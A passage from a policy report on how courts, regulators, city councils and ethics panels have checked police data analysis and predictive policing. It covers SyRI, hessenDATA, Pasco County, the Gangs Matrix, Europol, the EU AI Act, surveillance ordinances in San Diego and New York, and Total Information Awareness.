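The government refused to disclose the risk model, arguing that cheats would adapt to it. It told the judges that the system made fairly simple comparisons and did not learn from data, but the judges could not verify this. In February 2020 they ruled that the SyRI legislation violated Article 8. According to Nazir's *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, the main reasons were that outsiders could neither see how the system worked nor control it, and that it carried a substantial risk of discrimination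 against people in so-called problem neighborhoods. ESCR-Net's *Nederlands Juristen Comité voor de Mensenrechten et al. v. The Netherlands* describes the ruling as an order to stop using SyRI. The government did not appeal.

The government lost the case because of its secrecy, which usually protects surveillance programs from challenge. The judges could not determine whether the model discriminated, and they did not forbid the state from linking records under a better law. In 2024 the Dutch Senate approved a law, which critics call "Super SyRI", that lets partnerships of public bodies pool and analyze data on matters such as organized crime.

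### Hesse's police data platform

Germany's highest court, the Federal Constitutional Court, examined a police system in far more detail in *Automated data analysis* (2023). The state of Hesse had bought Palantir's Gotham software in 2017 and named it hessenDATA. The platform automatically copied three police databases, one of which held case files with details of witnesses, accident victims and people who had filed complaints. It could also use data from seized phones and, when police were trying to avert a danger, phone-network records. One request for the phones near a cell tower typically produced about 100,000 records.

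Police used hessenDATA in about 14,000 cases a year, and 2,099 people had access to it. Hesse's law allowed its use in "justified individual cases", either to avert a danger (2,000 cases) or, at an earlier stage, to prevent serious crimes (12,000 cases). Hamburg had passed nearly the same law but had never used it.

The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (GFF), a civil rights group that brings test cases, and other organizations filed complaints against both laws. The judges ruled only on the power to prevent crimes, because the complainants had not adequately shown how the other provisions might violate their rights. That left several questions open, including whether Hesse had enough safeguards for artificial intelligence.

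### How the German court set the legal threshold

The German constitution protects people's control over their personal data. The court held that automated analysis interferes with this right for everyone whose data goes into it, including witnesses whom the police never suspect. The interference can be lawful, but the more serious it is, the stronger the justification it needs.

The court began with purpose limitation, the rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another without new authority. (US lawsuits over tax records raise a similar issue.) Police may reuse data as a lead if the same agency is doing the same task to protect the same interests. They may use it for a new purpose only if collecting it again for that purpose, by equally intrusive means, would be constitutional. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers gets stronger protection, since a new danger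 must justify each use.

The judges then explained why purpose limitation might not be enough. The rule dates from a time when people did most of the work of linking records, and could learn only as much as their working hours allowed. Software does not have that limit, and can turn lawfully collected records into a profile of someone's movements, habits and relationships that no officer could have assembled by hand. The analysis can therefore be a separate intrusion, sometimes a worse one than the original collection.

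How intrusive an analysis is depends first on the data it uses. It is more intrusive if it covers more people, draws on data from other agencies or social networks, or includes biometric data. Legislators can reduce the intrusion by excluding people with no suspected link to crime, setting deletion dates or limiting which officers have access.

How serious the intrusion is also depends on the method. Looking up a known name in several databases is a mild intrusion. An open-ended search for statistical patterns is more serious because it can turn someone the police had no reason to look for into a suspect. The court considered forecasting dangerous places generally less serious than searching for information on particular people. It found software that rates how dangerous a person is especially intrusive.

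The seriousness of the intrusion then determines how much evidence of danger the police need and how serious the threatened harm must be:

| What the law lets police do | Evidence of danger | What must be at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Analyze broad data with powerful methods | An identifiable danger | Life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or vital infrastructure |
| Analyze data under strict limits on sources and methods | An identifiable danger | Something less weighty, such as preventing moderately serious crimes |
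| Analyze data under strict limits on sources and methods | Something less than an identifiable danger | Life, limb, liberty, the security of the state or vital infrastructure |
| Find only what officers could realistically find by hand, or only dangerous places | Some reason for the search | Whatever purpose limitation allows |

An "identifiable danger" requires specific facts indicating what kind of incident may happen, that it will happen within a foreseeable time, and who is likely to be involved. General experience of how criminals behave is not enough.

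Police could run even a broad analysis if they had evidence that a known man and two associates were preparing to attack a railway station within weeks. They could not do so if they knew only that a house had been burgled and that burglars often strike again. A legislature might still let them check one license plate against other burglary files, since an officer could do the same check by hand, only more slowly.

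Hesse and Hamburg had set almost no limits on data or methods, so their laws needed the strictest threshold, and they fell well short of it. Hesse argued that its police were more careful than the law required. The judges replied that they had to assess what a law permits, even if the police do not intend to use all the powers it grants or do not yet have the technology to do so. The limits must be in the legislation or in published rules that the legislation requires.

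The hearing also gave the judges reason to doubt Hesse's description of its practice. Police assumed that certain types of crime would always lead to more crime. Nobody labeled records by how police had obtained them, which made purpose limitation very hard to enforce. The interior ministry said nobody who appeared in the case files was "uninvolved" in the police sense.

The court struck down Hamburg's crime-prevention power immediately. It let Hesse keep using its own on stricter terms until September 30, 2023, at the latest, and HessenDATA never had to shut down. Under those terms, police needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger lives or the state. They also had to justify each analysis in writing and leave out data from wiretaps, informants and other intrusive methods.

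### What the court said about self-learning systems

The judges used "self-learning systems" to mean artificial intelligence that refines its own criteria or creates new ones. They worried that such a system might draw far-reaching conclusions about a person in a way nobody could check, so that nobody could find and correct errors. They also mentioned discrimination, and the risk that outsiders could secretly manipulate or read the data if the software came from a private company or a foreign state.

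The court allowed police to use self-learning systems only with special procedural safeguards, which the judgment does not spell out. If a legislature wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger, it must explicitly exclude these systems.

Hesse's current law is back before the court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, submitted an expert statement on it in March 2026, arguing that the law still lets whoever builds the system decide how it works. The club also says today's large language models cannot meet the legal requirements, because they make too many errors and nobody can reliably reproduce or trace their results.

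### More state laws, and new software

Bäuerle (2026) describes in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück* how the 2023 judgment led to more police data analysis powers. Hesse and Hamburg revised their laws, and other states and the federal government began drafting their own. Bäuerle points out that the court had also demanded changes without rejecting the powers completely in nearly three dozen earlier decisions on security agencies' information powers.

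The states have interpreted the judgment very differently. Verfassungsblog's *Patchwork Policing* (2025) compares two laws from November 2025. Baden-Württemberg's law specifies which kinds of data police may always use, which they may add when necessary and which they may never use. North Rhine-Westphalia's has few such limits and permits self-learning systems, which the state had previously prohibited. The article concludes that North Rhine-Westphalia's law does not meet the court's requirements, but the court has not ruled on it. In February 2026 the judges declined to hear GFF's 2022 complaint, which predated the amendments.

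GFF's *Information and resources on automated data analysis* lists two pending complaints. One, from June 2024, is that Hesse's amended law still leaves essential rules to the police. The Green party's group in the state parliament has also challenged that law in Hesse's own constitutional court (Landtagsfraktion Bündnis 90/Die Grünen Hessen, *Normenkontrollantrag*, 2025).

GFF's other complaint concerns Bavaria, where police are permitted to use Palantir's software even when there is no sign of danger, according to DW. GFF says police ran the software for at least a year before any law allowed it. heise's *Police Data Analysis* reports that they used real people's data for months without informing the state's data protection officer, Thomas Petri, who learned of it from the press.

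Monroy (2026), in *One of four German states ends Palantir contract*, reports that North Rhine-Westphalia's police will switch next year from Palantir to software from Celonis, a Munich company. Hesse's interior minister has said he is open to leaving Palantir, according to Rath (2026), in *Der „Einstieg in den Ausstieg“ von Palantir*. Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Trotz NRW-Ausstieg* reports that Baden-Württemberg is examining alternatives but still planned to have Palantir's software ready by the end of 2026. A German supplier may ease the court's concern about foreign access to the data, but switching to one does not affect the amount of data or the method of analysis, which determine the legal threshold.

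### Pasco County's list of predicted offenders

The lawsuit in Pasco County, Florida, was mainly about what deputies did to people after software flagged them. The sheriff's office scored residents on their criminal histories. In 2020 the Tampa Bay Times reported that the scores counted arrests even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and that people could gain points for appearing repeatedly in police reports as witnesses or victims.

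Deputies then kept visiting the people on the list and their families. One deputy wrote in an email that the goal was to "get them to move away or go to prison", according to the Institute for Justice (2025), the libertarian law firm that brought the case. Another boasted in a performance review of giving a mother so many citations that she was evicted.

The firm sued in federal court in March 2021 on behalf of one person on the list and three parents of listed children. They claimed that the program violated First Amendment freedom of assembly, Fourth Amendment protection from unreasonable searches and the Fourteenth Amendment right to due process, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*. The judge refused to dismiss the case in August, as the Institute for Justice's *Pasco Families Win Round One in Lawsuit Challenging Predictive Policing Program* (2021) reports.

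In 2022, the sheriff's office defended the program by saying it had reduced crime, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). A year later, the office told the court that it was phasing out the list. It also denied ever having practiced predictive policing, in a 2023 statement quoted by Brewminate.

The Pasco County sheriff settled in December 2024, just before a three-week trial was due to start. *Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) reports that the sheriff admitted repeated constitutional violations and pledged never to resume the program. A sheriffs' risk management fund paid the plaintiffs $105,000, according to 101.5 Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

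The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) keeps the case under the court's jurisdiction, which makes it stronger than a sheriff's promise because the plaintiffs can ask the same judge to enforce it. But a settlement sets no precedent, so another county's sheriff could start a similar program and argue the constitutional questions from the beginning.

### London's Gangs Matrix

London's Metropolitan Police created the Gangs Matrix, a database of suspected gang members, each with a violence score and a red, amber or green rating, in 2012, after the 2011 riots. In *Trapped in the Matrix* (2018), Amnesty International reported that the database held 3,806 people in October 2017 and that 78 percent of them were Black, compared with 13 percent of Londoners.

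The Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator, issued an enforcement notice to the Metropolitan Police over its Gangs Matrix in November 2018, after an investigation of about a year. The notice applied the Data Protection Act 1998, which required the police to process data fairly, keep no more than they needed and hold it securely. The investigators found that the Matrix did not clearly separate victims of gang crime from offenders, and that boroughs applied the rules inconsistently. Some boroughs kept informal lists of people the police had removed from the Matrix. The police also shared the full list with other bodies without regard to the risk each person posed.

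That sharing had already caused a leak in 2017, when a council employee in Newham, east London, emailed an unredacted version with 203 names to 44 recipients. Photographs of it later reached gang members. The Commissioner fined the council £145,000 in 2019. Investigators could not establish whether the leak led to any particular act of violence.

The notice gave the police six months to fix the faults but did not close the Matrix, because the Commissioner accepted that a gang database had a valid purpose. The police removed many names over the next few years. The musician Awate Suleiman and the campaign group UNJUST then challenged the Matrix in court, with help from the civil liberties group Liberty. In November 2022 the police settled and conceded that the way they ran the Matrix had breached the right to private life.

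London's police retired the Matrix in February 2024, more than five years after the notice. They replaced it with the Violence Harm Assessment, which still ranks people by the violence they are thought to cause but does not depend on gang membership. The notice identified the faults precisely and led to some corrections, but the police admitted the Matrix was unlawful only after a lawsuit.

### Europol's stored data

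Europol, the EU's police agency, analyzes data that national police forces send it, sometimes including the full contents of seized phones and servers. EU law allowed it to process data only on certain groups, such as suspects, their associates, victims and witnesses. A seized server may hold data on thousands of people who belong to none of these groups, and Europol can't tell which people those are until it examines the files.

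The European Data Protection Supervisor, which regulates EU bodies, opened an inquiry in 2019 and reprimanded Europol in 2020 for keeping such data without a proper time limit. The supervisor judged Europol's response inadequate and, in an order announced in January 2022, gave it six months to sort each new dataset. After that, Europol had to erase anything it had not linked to a permitted group. It had a year to do the same for data it already held. The Guardian reported that Europol's store held at least four petabytes (four million gigabytes).

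An amended Europol regulation took effect in June 2022, giving the agency 18 months to sort new data, with extensions up to three years. It also allowed Europol to keep older data if a member state or another authorized supplier confirmed that it was needed for an ongoing investigation. The European Data Protection Supervisor argued that this legalized past violations and undermined its independence. It asked the EU's General Court to annul the provisions on older data, but in September 2023 the court held that the supervisor had no standing to bring the case. The supervisor appealed.

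The order forced the EU to set a definite time limit, which the old rules had lacked. But before the deletion deadline arrived, the new law removed the duty to delete much of the older data. The regulator could enforce only the law as it stood, and the governments that wanted Europol to keep the data had helped write it.

### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Since February 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use in the EU of AI systems that predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling or on assessing personality traits. The ban applies even if no victim has sued. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The law's preamble gives examples of such data, including nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

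The ban has several exceptions and limits:

- Police may use AI to support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.
- Place-based prediction is generally allowed, according to the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, as long as it does not profile individuals.
- The Act does not cover systems used only for national security.

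The Act still allows police to use systems that predict whether a person will offend, provided the prediction does not rely on profiling alone. It classifies these systems as "high-risk", a category that carries duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. According to *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (Pfeffer, 2026), police data analysis tools usually belong in this category too.

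The word "solely" could permit much of what American police departments have tried. Chicago's model scored people on their arrests and on whether they had been shot. A vendor could argue that these are objective facts, so the score is not based solely on profiling. A critic could answer that an old arrest is not evidence that the person was involved in any particular new crime.

The Act also applies only to software that makes inferences, and its preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Los Angeles' LASER program, which added up fixed points, might therefore not be covered by a ban that would apply to a more accurate statistical model.

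Companies that break the prediction ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each country decides whether its public authorities can be fined, so a police force may face no financial penalty. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under the ban so far, and many countries missed the August 2025 deadline for naming the authorities that enforce the Act.

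### Speed, evidence and staying power

| Case | Time to the ruling, order or settlement | Immediate effect | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| SyRI | About 2 years | Program ended | New law allows other data partnerships |
| Hesse | Over 3 years | Stricter terms, platform kept running | Amended law, new challenges pending |
| Pasco County | Nearly 4 years | Promise never to resume, enforceable in court | No precedent for other counties |
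| Gangs Matrix | About 1 year | Six months to fix faults | Closed in 2024, replaced by another list |
| Europol | Under 3 years | Deadlines for deletion | New law before the last deadline |

Regulators had an advantage over the courts because they could open investigations and inspect records without waiting for someone who knew they were on a list. GFF's clients could challenge Hesse's law only because German courts accept complaints about secret surveillance from people who may be affected. In the United States, a plaintiff usually has to show a concrete injury, which was easier in Pasco County because deputies had gone to the plaintiffs' homes.

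Courts obtained evidence in other ways. The Pasco plaintiffs could demand the sheriff's internal documents before trial. The German judges questioned officials in public and learned how many cases Hesse ran and how it labeled its data. The Dutch judges never saw SyRI's risk model, but they treated the government's refusal to disclose it as a reason to rule against the government. If they had required the claimants to prove discrimination, that refusal would have protected SyRI.

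The orders lasted longest where the judges relied on a right that legislators could not easily change. Europol's legislators could rewrite an ordinary regulation within months, but German states can't overrule the constitutional court, so they have to draft laws that at least appear to satisfy it. Even then, a new law stays in force while the next complaint is pending. Hesse's police have used their amended law since 2023, and GFF's challenge to it was still undecided in 2026.

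### Do the limits cost investigations?

Police object that these limits make crimes harder to prevent and solve. Hesse's government told the constitutional court that automated analysis is essential because police receive ever more data in incompatible formats and often have little time to search it. When the state wrote its law, it cited the murders by the neo-Nazi group NSU, a case in which agencies had failed to share what they knew. The judges accepted that the software could produce useful information more effectively than less intrusive methods could.

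ntv's *Debatte über Polizei-Software "Hessendata" wieder im Fokus* (2026) credits the software with helping to solve murders and child abuse cases. Such cases are good evidence that it is useful, but weaker evidence against the court's limits. Where facts point to a coming attack on someone's life, the judgment allows even a broad analysis. The power it struck down was for preventing crimes, and the judges noted that police could not use it simply to prosecute past ones.

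Europol objected that six months was often too short, because the investigations it supports can last longer and involve very large datasets. This is plausible, especially when files are encrypted or in many languages. It is a reason to allow more time for difficult cases, but not to keep unsorted data indefinitely. Europol did not say in its public response how many investigations the order would have damaged.

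The evidence that lists of people work is mixed. A 2018 review for London's mayor found that people offended less after the police added them to the Gangs Matrix. But police tend to add people after a burst of offending, and many would probably have offended less anyway. The Tampa Bay Times found that property crime fell about as much in the largest neighboring jurisdictions as in Pasco County, while violent crime rose only in Pasco. Dutch reporters found in 2019 that SyRI's projects had not uncovered any new fraud.

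Hesse may have the records needed for a better test. For several months in 2023, its police had to meet the court's stricter interim conditions before running an analysis to prevent crimes. The state could publish how many analyses those conditions blocked and have independent reviewers check whether any of them would probably have helped prevent a crime that followed.

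## Local approval laws and civilian review boards

Police in Hesse and Pasco County had used their systems for years before a court stepped in. Some US cities try to act earlier through surveillance ordinances, which require police to disclose a surveillance tool before using it. In many cities, the council must also vote to approve the tool first. New Orleans had no such law in 2012.

### New Orleans and Palantir

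In February 2012 Mayor Mitch Landrieu signed an agreement that gave New Orleans free use of Palantir's software. Type Investigations (2018) uncovered the details six years later in an article published with The Verge. Palantir got free access to city data to train its software to forecast crime. Police used the software to link gang files, jail phone calls, social media posts and notes on street stops. They drew up a list of about 3,900 people whose ties to earlier shooters or victims seemed to put them at high risk of gun violence.

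The police used the list to pick people for meetings where officials threatened prosecution and offered help. Of the 308 people who attended between October 2012 and March 2017, 32 found work through the program, and 50 later ended up in detention.

Jason Williams, the council president, told the reporters he doubted that anyone on the council had known about Palantir's software. Because the software was free, it never went through procurement or appeared in a budget. The council also had no power to approve police contracts or policies. Two researchers who had helped design the gang database did not know that it fed the software.

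Two weeks after the story appeared, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement, according to Type Investigations' *New Orleans ends its Palantir predictive policing program* (2018). The publicity probably contributed, but the latest extension was due to expire that February and Landrieu was about to leave office.

The program was not strictly secret, since an ACLU writer had heard a presentation about it at a conference. The writer argued that this strengthened the case for an approval law, because busy council members will not find such programs on their own. New York's council was no better informed about its police department's use of Palantir, according to Just Security's *Palantir Contract Dispute Exposes NYPD's Lack of Transparency*.

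### How a surveillance ordinance works

San Diego's ordinance of 2022 has most of the usual parts. Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026) sets out the process for a new police tool:

1. The department checks whether the tool meets the law's definition of surveillance technology. Doing this for tools already in use produces an inventory.
2. Police write a use policy and present it at public meetings for every district where they plan to use the tool.
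3. They write an impact report that draws on residents' comments.
4. The Privacy Advisory Board, a civilian body, has 90 days to review both documents and make recommendations.
5. A council committee and then the full council vote.
6. Police report each year on how they used the tool, and the council can renew, change or cancel its approval.

Residents can sue if San Diego breaks its surveillance technology law. Before the law passed, police obtained a cap on attorneys' fees in such lawsuits and an exemption for city employees doing work for federal agencies such as the FBI, according to Gizmodo's *San Diego Citizens Wrest Control of Surveillance Tech*. The cap makes it harder for residents to find a lawyer to take a case.

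In New Orleans, the first step would have exposed the Palantir program, as long as the law covered free software as well as purchases. The council would then have learned from the impact report which records the software used, and would have had several chances to object before 2018 as annual reports came in.

San Diego's law requires the vote in step 5, while New York's requires only disclosure. Under a law like New York's, the New Orleans council would have learned of the program before it started but would have had to pass a new law to stop it.

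### Bans on predictive policing

Santa Cruz, California, was among the first US cities to adopt predictive policing and the first to ban it. Its council voted unanimously in June 2020 to prohibit both prediction software and facial recognition (Los Angeles Times, *Santa Cruz becomes the first U.S. city to ban predictive policing*, 2020). The police had already stopped using the software in 2017 under a new chief, Andy Mills. According to KQED, Mills supported the ban and said the software put officers in conflict with communities.

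The ban is also conditional. The *Surveillance technology ordinance* (2020) lets the council approve a system if it finds that the technology meets "scientifically validated and peer reviewed research", protects civil rights and will not perpetuate bias. A vendor could cite the Los Angeles trial of PredPol, which appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and found the software more accurate than police analysts. The bias requirement would be harder to meet, given what simulations and The Markup's data showed about where the software sends patrols.

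New Orleans banned predictive policing in December 2020, according to NACDL's *Garbage In, Gospel Out*. EFF notes that Oakland followed in January 2021 and was the first city to include such a ban in a broader approval law.

A local law does not guarantee that police will tell the council what they are doing. New Orleans later allowed its police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects, if they reported the searches to the council. In May 2025 The Washington Post revealed that officers had received automatic alerts from a private nonprofit's facial recognition cameras for about two years, and that the reports to the council had left this out. As with Palantir, the technology came from an outside partner and the public learned about it from the press.

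### San Diego's backlog

San Diego passed its ordinance after residents learned that police were using cameras in streetlights that the city had bought to monitor traffic and parking. The law also covered the more than 300 tools already in use across all departments, and the city had a year to get them approved. By July 2023 none had completed the process, and the council voted unanimously to extend the deadline to 2026 (Wray, 2023, *San Diego extends deadline for surveillance technology review by three years*).

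StateScoop reported that San Diego would need to review seven or eight technologies a month to meet the new deadline. The city's procedure required departments to submit at least one a month, and at that minimum rate, submitting 300 technologies would take 25 years.

City officials called the process too cumbersome, and in 2024 the council narrowed the law. Databases and security cameras, among other tools, no longer need public review, according to Axios. Pegah Parsi, the advisory board's vice chair, told Courthouse News that the changes had "stripped significant amount of oversight from the community". The database exemption is especially important for data fusion because the city could interpret it to cover software like that used in New Orleans.

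The annual reports were weak too. In April 2025, the board recommended that the council approve the police report only with modifications, partly because police had used few and inconsistent measures of performance (San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *San Diego Police Department's 2025 Annual Surveillance Report* (2025)). Without adequate measures, the council can't tell whether a tool works well enough to keep. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board (2026) issued the first version of a guide to complying with the ordinance in March 2026, about three and a half years after the law passed.

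### San Diego cancels its license plate readers

In August 2023 San Diego's council approved a network of 500 streetlight cameras with Flock license plate readers, although the advisory board had voted against it. The council renewed its support several times, the last time in June 2026. Five months later it voted 7–0, with two members absent, to end the program.

Opinion on the council had already begun to shift. In October a committee voted to end the contract, as reported by Bowen (2026), in *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock*. One longtime supporter, Stephen Whitburn, had changed sides because residents feared that immigration agents were using the data. Then, on November 12, news broke that police had allegedly used the readers to track one of their own officers and a domestic violence victim during an internal investigation. Another supporter, Raul Campillo,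 withdrew his backing, and Mayor Todd Gloria promised not to veto a cancellation. These events appear in PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026), a republished report by the public broadcaster KPBS. (PANA is an immigrant and refugee group that campaigned against the cameras.)

The ordinance made it easy for the council to act quickly. The council was already due to review the technology in December, and its president moved the item up to November 16. By noon the next day, every officer had lost access except two administrators closing down the system, according to *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article republished by PANA. Police may keep data they had already saved as evidence, and the rest is to be deleted.

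But the council had repeatedly approved the readers before reporters revealed the alleged misuse. It is also unclear whether the change will last. San Diego switched off its earlier streetlight cameras in 2020 but approved the new ones only three years later.

### Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco

Oakland, Seattle and San Francisco also require elected officials to approve surveillance technology, and Oakland's privacy commission became a model for other cities. But in December 2025 Oakland's council approved a Flock camera contract that the commission had voted against. Seattle's council likewise approved police surveillance cameras and a real-time crime center in October 2024 over the objections of its civilian working group.

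Seattle's experience also shows a weakness at the inventory stage. In their study of the city's ordinance, *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Young, Katell and Krafft found that in some notable cases, city employees had not recognized that a tool they were describing relied on an algorithm or machine learning. A council reading such a description would not know to ask about error rates or bias.

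San Francisco voters weakened their approval law in March 2024. Under Proposition E, police no longer need a majority vote of the Board of Supervisors before they start using a new technology. They must send the board a policy for it within a year, and they can continue using it unless the board rejects the policy. A vote by officials also does not control how police use a tool afterward, as the city's audit of improper license plate searches showed.

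### New York's disclosure law

New York City's Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act, passed in June 2020, requires the New York Police Department (NYPD) to publish a policy for each surveillance technology, at least 90 days before using a new one. The policy must describe what the tool can do, who may use it and how long police keep the data. The act does not let the council reject a tool. The city's inspector general for the police must check every year whether the department follows these policies.

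The NYPD published 36 policies in April 2021, but most were too general for the inspector general to carry out the required audit, according to the New York City Department of Investigation's *An Assessment of NYPD's Response to the POST Act* (2022). Many repeated the same wording, which did not specify which outside agencies could get the data or how long police would keep it. The inspector general still found that the department had largely met the law's requirements for the policies, so much of the fault lay in the law. For example, the law required the policies to address the unequal effects of each *policy* on protected groups, but not those of the technology itself, which only five of the 36 policies discussed.

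The NYPD covered several technologies with one policy, arguing that many of them worked in the same way and that the law did not require a full inventory. The inspector general replied that this would let police add a new tool to an existing group and skip the 90-day notice. The next audit supported this concern, finding that the NYPD had not issued a new policy for any of the five technologies it examined from 2023, including a robot dog and a device for attaching GPS trackers to cars.

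The inspector general made 15 recommendations in 2022, and the department rejected most of them. At a hearing in February 2025, council members heard that vague policies and grouping had continued (citymeetings.nyc's *Recent reports and ongoing challenges in NYPD's compliance with the POST Act* (2025)). The council amended the law that year, and by February 4, 2026, the NYPD had rewritten all its policies. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Twelfth Annual Report on 26 Publicly Issued Reports* (2026) shows the effect on the 15 recommendations:

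| Status | Before the rewrite | After |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented | 0 | 6 |
| Partly implemented | 0 | 3 |
| Accepted in principle | 2 | 2 |
| Under consideration | 2 | 1 |
| Rejected | 11 | 3 |

The department accepted several recommendations it had refused for years after the amendment made them legal duties, which is good evidence that the amendment mattered. The NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), one of the rewritten policies, cites the amendment as the reason for its revision. The department can also change without a new law. In March 2025, before the amendment passed, it accepted all ten recommendations from an audit of its drone policy (NYPD, 2025), and it had fully carried out seven by February 2026.

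Most of the progress has been in the text of the policies. The NYPD has agreed to track each time it gives surveillance data to an outside agency and to audit its use of facial recognition, but it has not finished either task. It still refuses to give the inspector general the data rules in its contracts with vendors. It has also rejected a recommendation to set up ways of checking that officers follow each technology's policy. Without such checks, the inspector general may struggle to do the audit that the law has required since 2020.

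### Does review delay useful tools?

Police and city officials often object that these laws slow down useful technology, and San Diego's figures partly support them. The city's review process completed no reviews in its first ten months, which shows it was not working. The law's broad definition made matters worse by sending library and parks equipment to the board along with police tools. StateScoop also reported low attendance at some of the public meetings.

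The backlog mostly delayed oversight, however, because the 300 technologies were already in use and the extension let departments keep using them without approval. The new plate readers were approved much faster, going from a public proposal in March 2023 to approval in August. Five months could matter in an emergency, but that wait, like New York's shorter 90-day notice, is brief compared with the years that cities keep such systems.

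A city could reduce its review workload by reviewing the most intrusive tools first and using a short form for simple ones. San Diego instead exempted whole categories of tools, including databases, which can be among the most intrusive a police department has.

### Is approval a formality?

Critics on the other side say review boards legitimize surveillance without changing much. Decisions in Oakland, Seattle and San Diego partly support this view, since each council approved a major camera or plate-reader system that its civilian reviewers had opposed. The bans are weak evidence against it, because Santa Cruz banned software its police had stopped using three years earlier.

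But a high approval rate would not prove that review has no effect, because police may drop proposals they expect to lose or add limits to win votes. To measure this, a city would have to publish how many proposals its departments withdrew or changed during review, as well as how many the council rejected. San Diego's cancellation also shows that a council can end a large program by vote, although it took three years, a shift in national politics and an alleged abuse.

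New York's police had even less reason to fear rejection, because nobody could vote against their policies. Even so, the council amended the law to correct many of the specific faults that the inspector general had reported. Disclosure can therefore lead to change, but the amendment came more than two years after the first audit, and the police could keep using the tools in the meantime.

### The West Midlands ethics committee

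Police forces in England and Wales have tried a weaker form of review, in which outside experts advise but have no vote. West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. It reviews proposed data projects and publishes its papers and advice.

In April 2019 The Guardian reported that the committee had raised concerns about a prediction project. The committee had seen no assessment of the project's effect on privacy. It also warned that stop-and-search records would include people on whom officers had found nothing, and could introduce police bias into the model.

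The committee's best-known case was Most Serious Violence, a national model whose development West Midlands Police led with Home Office funding. The model scored people already known to the police on their chance of committing a first violent offense with a gun or knife within two years. Developers used records on about 2.4 million people from the West Midlands and 1.1 million from West Yorkshire. They initially reported that up to 75 percent of the people the model flagged would commit such an offense.

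That figure was wrong because of a coding error in the training data. After the developers corrected it, the hit rate fell below 20 percent in both forces, so more than four in five people flagged would have been false positives. Wired reported in August 2020 that all the committee's experts had rejected the model, and that the police had stopped developing it in that form. Officers never used it in their work.

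The police followed the committee's advice, but they also had their own reason to stop, because the corrected model was very inaccurate. The developers, not the committee, had found the error. The committee's main contribution was to review the model before officers used it and to publish the papers, from which reporters learned of the error. By contrast, Chicago's police began using their list in 2013, three years before RAND published the first independent evaluation of it.

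Evidence of the committee's wider influence is weaker. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* reports that officers learned about the legal, technical and ethical aspects of AI from the committee, and that one said they had their "eyes opened". Marion Oswald, who presented the study's findings, also chairs the committee (Oswald, in *Bridging the gap*). The University of Northampton's *BRAID webinar* (2025) lists one of the study's lessons as the need to explain clearly how police will use a tool, so that reviewers can weigh its benefits and harms together. A count of projects the force changed or dropped on the committee's advice would be stronger evidence, along with a later check on whether officers kept to any limits.

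### Cambridgeshire's new panel

In August 2026 the Cambridgeshire Police and Crime Commissioner, Darryl Preston, invited experts in AI, law, ethics and other fields to join the county's first panel on police use of AI. The panel will only advise, but the commissioner's office will record its feedback and monitor any actions that follow, which could make it easier to tell whether police act on the advice. Preston left the terms of reference in draft so members could help write them. *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (Elworthy, 2026) reported on the panel in November amid concerns about transparency and fairness.

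Neighboring Bedfordshire offers a possible model. Its Police and Crime Commissioner's draft terms provide for quarterly meetings, an independent chair and published minutes, with exceptions for confidential or security matters. Police representatives may attend but not vote.

Both panels depend on police and crime commissioners. In November 2025 the British government announced that it would abolish those posts in May 2028, so someone else would have to appoint the panels' members and check whether the police followed their advice.

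## Case histories of data moved from one purpose to another

Approval laws and ethics panels mostly review tools before police use them. But an agency can learn a great deal about people without a new tool if another agency shares its records. Much of the evidence on such transfers comes from case histories, which follow one program or one set of records over several years.

A case history can show the order of events, such as whether a judge ruled before or after the data moved, and how a new use came about. It can't show how common such uses are. The three cases here became known because someone sued, investigated or talked to a reporter, so transfers that went smoothly or that nobody noticed are missing.

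### Total Information Awareness

In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, started a program called Total Information Awareness. John Poindexter, a retired admiral and former national security adviser to President Reagan, ran it. Poindexter reasoned that terrorists planning an attack have to buy things, travel and move money, so they leave traces in ordinary records. Analysts would imagine an attack, work out which transactions it required and search for people whose records matched. Those records could include airline bookings, bank payments or medical files, which companies and agencies had gathered for reasons unrelated to terrorism.

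The program was still research in 2003, when DARPA told Congress that it was testing the software on invented data and on intelligence that agencies already held lawfully. DARPA was also paying for work on a "privacy appliance", which would log searches and hide people's names until an analyst had authority to see them. Critics doubted that such safeguards would hold. Plotters are also so rare that even a good pattern for finding them would mostly match innocent people, as lists of likely shooters do.

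Congress stopped the program in two steps. In February 2003 it gave the Pentagon 90 days to explain the program or lose the money, and barred its use on Americans without specific approval from Congress. In September it ended the funding and closed Poindexter's office. Poindexter had already resigned over a different project, a market in which traders could have bet on events such as terrorist attacks.

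Legislators had therefore acted before the system went into regular use, unlike in the cases of PredPol in Los Angeles and Palantir in New Orleans. But the law that ended the funding also allowed money in a classified annex to pay for counterterrorism analysis tools, provided agencies used them abroad or against people who were not US citizens. In 2006 the journalist Shane Harris reported in National Journal that two main parts of the program had moved to a research office at the National Security Agency's headquarters. The prototype that tied the tools together had been renamed Basketball, and a project on software for teams of analysts had been renamed Topsail. The Associated Press had reported in 2004 that the research on protecting privacy had ended, so if both accounts are right, work on the analysis tools continued without it.

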